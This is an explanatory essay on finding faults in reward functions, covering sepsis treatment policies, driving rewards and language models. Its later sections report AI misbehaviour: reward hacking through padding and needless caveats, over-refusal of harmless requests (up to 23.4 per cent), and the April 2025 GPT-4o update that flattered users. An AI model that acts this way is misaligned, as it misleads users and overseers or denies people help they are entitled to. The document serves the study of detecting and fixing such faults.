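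Every disagreement removes evidence, so the estimate is least reliable where the policies differ most. Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming that their policy takes its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and another action the other 1 per cent, so no record has a weight of exactly zero. But that 1 per cent is split among 24 actions, so a single disagreement still makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would, if the doctors were equally likely to choose either action.

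The patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy's choice may also be unusually healthy. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs, and have a 5 per cent death rate. The other 40 are severely ill and all receive drugs; 40 per cent of them die, but 80 per cent would die without drugs. Overall mortality under the doctors is 19 per cent. A policy of never giving drugs matches the doctors' decisions only for the mildly ill, so its estimated mortality is 5 per cent, although its true mortality would be 35 per cent.

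In the real data, Gottesman and colleagues similarly found that, with one standard estimator, never giving either treatment appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) likewise reports estimates that rank the AI Clinician above the doctors, and giving no drugs above both. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out such estimates because an obviously bad sepsis policy can score very well.

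The AI Clinician's estimated value looks too high. It was 84.5 in the other hospitals, against 56.9 for the doctors. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, 84.5 means that at most 8 per cent of patients would have died, compared with 16.4 per cent in the records. Better doses of two treatments seem unlikely to halve deaths.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's and rose as the difference between the doses grew. This may not be independent support for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with distance from almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses.

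Newer work tries to keep policies within the range that the records can test. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) selects policies on both estimated value and effective sample size, which indicates how many patients' worth of evidence the estimate uses. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to imitate doctors, have it propose several treatments, and use a separate value estimate to choose among them. On MIMIC-III patients kept out of training, the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' on the paper's scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

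Keeping the policy close to the doctors' choices makes the estimate more credible, although Pei and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee enough records for every treatment the policy selects. It also makes the policy less useful for finding reward faults, because a policy limited to doctor-like treatments shows little of what its reward would otherwise encourage.

### A dispute over low blood pressure

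In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues traced one alleged danger to the reward. They didn't have the original code, so they rebuilt the system from its description, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They plotted its recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was often below the recommended 65 mm Hg, but the policy advised no treatment.

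Jeter and colleagues argue that a reward based only on long-term survival doesn't teach the policy to treat low blood pressure, because the policy earns nothing when the pressure recovers. They want the reward to include short-term goals as well.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed out that the rebuilt model was very different from theirs and that one patient proves little. The patient's doctors had also tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so something outside the chart probably explained the case. The developers defended the reward by arguing that survival is what matters to patients and that treating for better short-term readings can make long-term survival worse.

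The developers have the better argument about the choice of reward. Points for blood pressure would reward the policy for improving a reading that doctors can improve by giving too much fluid, which harms the patient. But the developers' reply doesn't prove that the original policy handles low blood pressure well. To diagnose a disagreement, someone has to judge what follows from the policy's choice and from the doctor's, and the records contain only what followed from the doctor's. A developer could simulate the other outcome from logged data, as Yao and colleagues do, but the simulation would be least accurate for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Komorowski and colleagues concede that where the policies differ, "little inference can be drawn" about either.

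A learned policy can also go wrong because of how the data are summarized, which changing the reward wouldn't correct. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure plummets and then recovers after a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step. The summary of that step can show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so a policy might learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

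Gottesman and colleagues found other causes in their own experiments:

- **Missing evidence.** Some policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With no untreated patients for comparison, the program concluded that doing something rare might be better.
- **Missing actions.** A policy whose only possible treatment was to put patients on a ventilator did so noticeably more often than doctors. The excess disappeared when the researchers also let it give fluids and vasopressors.
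- **An arbitrary description of the patient.** The researchers sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. Policies trained on the new states agreed with the first policy on only about 26 per cent of treatments, although the data and the reward were the same.

Given the last result, a policy that disagreed with doctors on three-quarters of decisions wouldn't cast doubt on its reward by that figure alone.

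### Changing the reward and testing again

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did change the reward in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 recorded steps from MIMIC-III.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
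|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | no fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | maximum fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

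The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the third row of the table, the difference wasn't significant.

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions, and trained a new policy. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The next table shows the number of steps with at least one of the four hazards. A single step can have more than one.

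| Policy | Hazardous decisions | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained policy made 12 per cent fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors, but the original policy had already achieved more than half of that reduction. Changing the reward removed 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 hazardous recommendations, or about 6 per cent.

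The size of the penalty may explain this. On the 2018 scale, survival is worth 200 points more than death, so a 30-point penalty offsets a gain of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. A policy that wrongly expects a hazardous dose to improve survival by more than that will still recommend it. How the program groups patients could also contribute. If patients with pressures of 54 and 60 fall into the same state, the policy must give them the same dose.

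This is probably the closest published case to the whole cycle of finding a difference, changing the reward and retesting. But the hazards came from written rules rather than a search for disagreements with doctors, and the doctors did worst by those rules. If doctors had been the reference, a policy that left low blood pressure untreated would have matched them more than half the time, and the comparison would have missed much of the problem.

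The retest also used the training data and counted the same hazards that the new reward penalised. It shows that the penalty influenced the policy, but not that patients would do better. The penalty also may not explain all of the change, because Festor and colleagues used a different training method. They trained the new policy with Q-learning, which learns directly from recorded sequences of decisions, whereas the 2018 policy was computed from a model of the patients. Q-learning with the old reward would have been a useful control.

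Their off-policy estimates are inconclusive. The values are 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale is the same as in the 2018 study, the original policy would save almost everyone and the doctors would lose half their patients, but 18.9 per cent of the MIMIC-III patients in that study died within 90 days.

### What the doctors knew

Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions may have been correct. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate (high lactate is a sign of poor circulation). The doctors may have judged that these patients were coping. Other patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, despite efforts to exclude such patients from the study. Doctors also raise blood pressure on purpose after some brain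 haemorrhages.

A doctor at the bedside also sees things that aren't in any database. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, a 2021 review, gives the example of fluid loss that hospitals can't record electronically. A program may recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. In a list of disagreements, the doctor would appear to be withholding treatment for no reason.

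Hidden information can also create an apparent benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 commentary, discusses a study of more than 14,000 patients in which Kalitmouttou and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. They projected that following the policy would reduce the odds of death by 19 per cent. The commentary explains the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for such a result. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives an E-value of about 1.46, using the usual approximation for common outcomes. A hidden factor associated with both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could therefore explain the entire benefit. A doctor's impression of how fast a patient is getting worse might well be that strongly associated with both.

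Sometimes the doctors are wrong. *Smart Imitator*, a 2025 paper, also reports learned policies that give more vasopressor than doctors do, and it cites clinical trials in which greater use seemed to improve outcomes. Those trials are better evidence than agreement between two learned policies, which may have the same gaps in their data.

Without running a trial, a developer can ask other doctors to judge the doses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* assembled 24 patient scenarios for a 2023 experiment on how AI advice affects prescribing. Experts chose half of them to include cases where the AI Clinician's doses matched the recorded ones for both drugs, and cases where they matched for only one. Reviewers could judge a similar set without knowing which doses came from the policy, and say what else they would want to know about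 each patient. Their answers would help show which measurements are missing from the state description, but not what would have happened if the patient had received the other dose.

### Testing a driving reward on whole trips

A developer can test a reward function without knowing what would have happened to anyone. It is enough to describe two complete trips, decide which is better, and calculate their scores. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, include this among eight checks for reward functions:

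1. Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of its results?
2. Does it rank trips as people would?
3. Does it accept more risk than people would?
4. Does it encourage bad behaviour that the trained policy has learned?
5. Does it omit an outcome that matters?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designers tune it by trial and error until the agent behaved well?
8. Is the published description of the task incomplete?

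Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. They were confident that 13 of the 19 rewarded a particular way of driving. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

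For the second check, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those, including one from a racing video game, gave the crash the higher score.

One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h gained, and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision with full damage and 2 for being entirely in the wrong lane. On a 1-kilometre route at 60 km/h, the scores are:

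- **Crash halfway:** 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501
- **Stay parked:** 0
- **Arrive safely:** 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

A car trained on this reward wouldn't necessarily learn to crash, since arriving safely earns twice as many points as crashing. But the reward would undervalue caution. A car that crashes on every second trip averages 752 points, while one that completes 70 per cent of its trips and stays parked for the rest averages 702.

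The third check asks how much risk the reward accepts. If $p$ is the share of trips that end safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{safe}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. A reward for crossing road junctions passed the second check, with −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for success. Solving for $p$ gives 0.835, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes slightly more than five trips for each crash.

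Knox and colleagues used US crash statistics to estimate how far various groups drive between collisions, which provides a human standard for comparison. Under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a crash every 1.02 kilometres would be acceptable. That is about 2,000 times their rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points to require even these teenagers' level of safety on 1-kilometre trips.

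With a penalty this large, an unskilled agent could learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training.

The results depend on some assumptions. Knox and colleagues assumed, without surveying anyone, that people would prefer the parked car, though this is hard to dispute. They also estimated some speeds and distances, and added up rewards without a discount, although nearly all the papers had used one in training. The scores therefore reveal faults in the reward functions but don't predict how often the trained cars would crash.

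Knox and colleagues suggest using the same checks on learned reward models. To look for a loophole, they take a trip with bad behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compare the two trips' scores. For the car that cuts in on the motorway, the second trip could be a recording of a good driver merging behind in similar traffic.

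## Language models compared before and after reward training

Developers of language models can give two models the same prompt as often as they like, so they don't have the hospital's problem. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so the states are the same for both models unless a conversation is long enough for each answer to influence the user's next message.

It is hard to define a disagreement between two language models. Two cars can both merge behind, but two models will almost never write the same 300 words, so a test for different actions would flag nearly every prompt. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the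 same questions again and reported self-disagreement rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. At 7 per cent, a developer would find 70 disagreements in 1,000 prompts without changing the model. Comparing a model with itself is therefore a useful control, like comparing the two driving policies trained on the same reward.

### A baseline, not an expert

The usual reference policy is the same model before reward training. Developers already have it, and it shares the trained model's design and most of its knowledge. The log-ratio identity relates the difference between the two models to the reward, at least if training reached its optimum.

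But nobody has shown that the earlier model answers well. Developers trained it further to get better answers, so many of the differences should be improvements, and a person or another trusted judge has to decide which ones are. The comparison also misses any fault the earlier model already had, such as going along with users' mistakes.

### Rebuilding the reward from two sets of answers

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer what reward training taught a model by comparing its answers with the starting model's. They don't need the original reward model, or even the probabilities the two models give to their answers.

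For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the starting model, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. Call the starting model $\pi_0$, the trained model $\pi$ and the answers $y_0, \dots, y_K$. The probability that $y_i$ is the trained model's answer is proportional to

$$\pi(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j \ne i}\pi_0(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x)}\prod_{j}\pi_0(y_j \mid x)$$

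The last product is the same for every $i$, so it cancels. By the log-ratio identity, the remaining ratio is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

where $R$ is the reward divided by $\beta$. A network that scores each answer and predicts these probabilities correctly must therefore have learned the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt.

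In the earlier example of a question containing a mistake, the starting model went along with the mistake 20 per cent of the time and the trained model 50 per cent. Suppose the network is given one answer from each model, and one answer goes along with the mistake while the other corrects it. The probability that the trained model wrote the agreeable answer and the starting model wrote the correction is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the probability of the reverse is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The network should therefore pick the agreeable answer as the trained model's 80 per cent of the time, which requires scoring it $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ higher than the correction. The log-probabilities gave the same difference.

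*IR³* calls the trained model the "expert". In inverse reinforcement learning, the expert is whatever produced the behaviour that the algorithm tries to explain. Here that is the learned policy, which may be hacking its reward, so "expert" does not imply good behaviour.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models and a starting model built on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. In their introduction, they report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the reconstructed and real rewards in every case, but their detailed results show rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. In comparisons between two answers, both rewards were higher for the same answer 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

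The researchers then trained the starting model again, using the reconstructed reward. On average, the starting model earned 2.15 points of real reward, the original trained model 4.55 and the new one 4.41, so the new model recovered 94 per cent of the gain. GPT-4 chose the new model's answers over the original trained model's in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Training directly on the pairs gave a slightly higher score (4.52 points) but did not produce a separate reward to inspect.

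This is strong evidence that the method can recover most of a reward when reward training is the only change. A commercial update may also include new data and other kinds of training. The network learns to recognise the trained model from any available clue, so it could give a high "reward" to behaviour that came from the new data.

### Splitting the reward into features

A network that outputs one score is no easier to read than the original reward model. Beigi and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. Because the reward network computes its score from that activity with a simple weighted sum, the score splits up the same way:

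$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $\omega_i$ is how many points the feature adds per unit of activity. The researchers find the passages that activate a feature most and have a language model summarise what those passages share.

Finding the features behind reward hacking requires between 100 and 500 answers already known to be hacked. For each feature, the method takes the feature's average contribution to the score on these answers, subtracts its average on ordinary answers, and divides by the standard deviation on ordinary answers. It flags the feature if the result is above 2 and the feature's contribution to the score on hacked answers is positive. The figures below are illustrative.

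| Feature | Average on ordinary answers | Standard deviation | Average on hacked answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains each step | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Restates the question | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Explaining each step adds more points to the hacked answers, but it adds nearly as many to ordinary ones. Restating the question is the only behavior that crosses the threshold.

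On a model that padded its answers, the method flagged 22 features. Eight related to wordy elaboration, six to repetition, five to needless caveats and three to padding with lists. On a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19 features, including some related to stock refusals and hedging phrases.

The flagged features' total contribution can also be used to detect hacking in individual answers, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 for three kinds of hacking. A threshold on the proxy reward achieved 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules made for each kind of hacking achieved 0.58 to 0.79. The rule for padded answers scored highest, at 0.79 compared with 0.88 for *IR³*, so some of the method's advantage disappears when the developer already knows what to measure. The results vary less than those on Polynomaly, but the Polynomaly detectors didn't start with examples of hacking.

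That requirement matters most for debugging. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it limits the method to faults somebody has anticipated. A developer who has never noticed the model flattering people has no flattering answers to supply. The developer could still read through the features that add the most points, but would have to judge without help which ones should add them.

### Four ways to retrain

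Once the reward is split into a clean part and a hacking part, Beigi and colleagues retrain the model in one of four ways:

- **Clean reward:** reward only the clean part.
- **Penalty:** reward the clean part and subtract points for the hacking part.
- **Cap:** reward the clean part while keeping the hacking part below a limit, typically 10 to 20 per cent of its original level.
- **Selection:** sample 16 answers to each prompt, choose the one that scores best with the penalty, discard it if its hacking part is still too high, and train the model to imitate the rest.

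The table compares these with ordinary reward training, a length penalty, and InfoRM, an earlier method from Miao and colleagues. The two reward columns come from a test with a known measure of quality, and the two refusal columns come from the over-cautious model.

| Method | True quality | Proxy reward minus true quality | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
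| Ordinary reward training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Cap | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Selection | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The penalty cut refusals of harmless requests by almost two-thirds without making the model more willing to help with harmful ones. Selection had smaller effects here, but it needed 5 to 10 hours of GPU time, compared with 20 to 50 for the others. Its results against padding were mixed. It won the most comparisons with answers of the same length (71.8 per cent), but it also gave answers that were both longer and worse than the alternatives more often than any of the other three methods.

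These large improvements support targeting particular features over restraining the whole model. However, the tests cover the same kinds of hacking that supplied the examples, so they don't show whether a repaired model finds a different weakness in the reconstructed reward, which is itself a learned, imperfect model.

A developer who has the reward model can look for features in it directly instead of reconstructing it. *IR³* is most useful to someone who has only the two language models.

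### Listing differences in the answers

Model diffing searches for systematic differences between two models without requiring anyone to say in advance what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this using only the models' answers:

1. They give both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
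2. For each prompt, a language model lists how the two answers differ.
3. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in one sentence, such as "gives shorter answers".
4. The program attributes the behaviour to whichever model showed it more often, and drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65 per cent of the differences.
5. A language model checks each sentence on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model the sentence describes.

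The check measures frequency, the share of prompts where the behaviour distinguishes the answers, and accuracy, how often it then identifies the right model. In one test, researchers had trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model on risky financial advice. The method identified unethical, dangerous or harmful advice as a behaviour of the trained model, with an accuracy of 100 per cent and a frequency of 3.4 per cent (17 of 500 prompts). It also detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68.

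The method's main weakness is that it can miss faults that don't show in the model's answers. In a second test, researchers had trained a model to assume that its user was a woman, but the method found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and more invented facts. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Rare faults are also hard to find, because a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand would appear only about once in 1,000 prompts, which is too seldom to form a group. A developer who suspects a certain kind of fault should therefore choose prompts that could bring it out.

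Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google hadn't documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9 per cent of answers, up from 0.7 per cent, and equations in 11.1 per cent, up from 5.2 per cent. A reward model that gives higher scores to neat formatting could have caused this, but so could new training examples, and we can't determine which from the answers alone.

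Other methods try to reduce false findings or reveal subtler changes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a program that splits the prompts into separate sets, proposes a difference from about 20 pairs of answers, and then tests it statistically. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. These probabilities can shift even on text unrelated to the new behaviour, so the method might detect a change that doesn't yet appear in the answers.

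### Comparing what happens inside the models

A hidden assumption may be easier to find in a model's internal activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extend the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning one dictionary of features that describes the activity of both. An ordinary network of this kind favours features that the models share, because each one helps to describe both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model, with features that can describe only that model.

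The researchers trained the dictionary on 100 million matched pairs of activity from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures. One feature found only in Qwen controlled its agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. A feature found only in Llama made that model assert American superiority.

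The researchers had expected to find political features, but when they compared two other models, they also found an unexpected feature that makes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The method is less reliable than these examples suggest. Most of the features it assigned to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across five training runs, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features about Chinese politics two or three times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains that some false findings arise because further training can change how a model represents an idea, and the dictionary may then treat an old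 idea as a new one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle when one model is a further-trained version of the other. This is a more serious problem for reward debugging, because a developer would make exactly that comparison before and after reward training. They also make no claim about where the features came from. The Communist Party feature could come from Qwen's training text, examples written by people, or a reward, so a developer who finds it knows what to investigate but not which part of training to change.

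### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that compares successive models by the wrong measure can release a worse one, as an update to ChatGPT shows. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

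OpenAI explained the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

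A new signal can reverse a preference even if the old one has no fault. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A developer who checked each signal separately would find nothing new in the second row. The fault lies in the weights.

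OpenAI had compared the new model with the old one before the release. Results from its standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". Others worried about the change in its tone and style, though none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the user trial and released the model.

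The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users rate flattering answers more highly, their ratings will both train the model to flatter and make the flattering model score better in the trial. The expert testers were the closest to an independent reference, since they knew the old model and the company's written standards for behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

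By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the flattery before release. That seems plausible, because the flattery was obvious in ordinary answers, and a method like the one Kempf and colleagues used could have detected it from those answers alone. But nobody seems to have published such a test on the two versions. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the new signal and retrained the model, so its account of the cause is credible but unproven.

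### Tracing a difference to the reward

A developer with access to the reward model can adapt the loophole check that Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. Suppose model diffing shows that a trained model goes along with users' mistakes more often than before. The developer corrects the mistake in each such answer, keeps the rest as close to the original as possible, and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. If the original answers usually score higher, the reward model probably encouraged the change in behavior. If the corrected answers score higher, the cause is more likely to be new training data or something the model learned from other prompts.

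In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. Mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, a rate per answer about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other answers. OpenAI then found a reward signal that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to otherwise similar answers that did not, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

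The habit of mentioning goblins had also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks this can happen when developers reuse a model's answers as training data. According to *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, removed the reward signal, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. Correcting a reward therefore doesn't undo its effects on data that later models learn from.

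This case is clearer than the GPT-4o update because OpenAI identified a specific preference in the reward. It was also easy to measure, since a program can count the word "goblin", while flattery has no such marker.

### Searching the reward model for biases

Developers can also look for biases in a reward model before training anything on it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model read answers with their scores and guess which features raise the score. Other language models then edit answers to add or remove each suspected feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a trusted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer with the feature less than half the time. The program keeps the most promising guesses, proposes variations on them, and repeats the process.

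This resembles comparing a policy with an expert, except that it compares two judges, the reward model and Claude. It also depends on the expert in the same way, since it will miss any bias that Claude shares with the reward model.

One search for biases tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, ten of which passed a final test on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search program found it by chance, after an answer with a typing error led it to try variations on untidy text. In a more worrying bias, adding plausible details about an event that never happened raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, while Claude preferred the invented version only 16 per cent of the time.

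In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. They test each explanation by adding the behaviour cited to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the first change raises the score and the second lowers it, the explanation becomes a good example for further training. Their best model passed both tests 48 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o on the same reward model. More than half of its explanations failed at least one test, so developers should test each one before acting on it.

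From 50 pairs of answers, the method identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. He and colleagues then retrained three reward models on examples where the worse answer had one of these features. Their average score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 72.5 to 78.2, but the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2. The advantage was larger on a test of bias in judging answers, where the targeted examples raised the average from 69.1 to 73.9 and the ordinary data raised it to 70.5.

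In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as a preference for the styles of particular language models. *BiasReducer* (2026) presents a way to weaken such preferences by adjusting only the last step of the reward model's calculation. The method improved scores on three tests by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models.

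Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn to exploit a bias in the reward model if it rarely writes the kind of text the bias favors. For example, if a reward model gives extra points for putting three spaces between words, a chatbot that never does this won't learn to. Comparing the language model before and after reward training shows which biases it has learned, while searching the reward model can reveal those that longer or more aggressive training might bring out.
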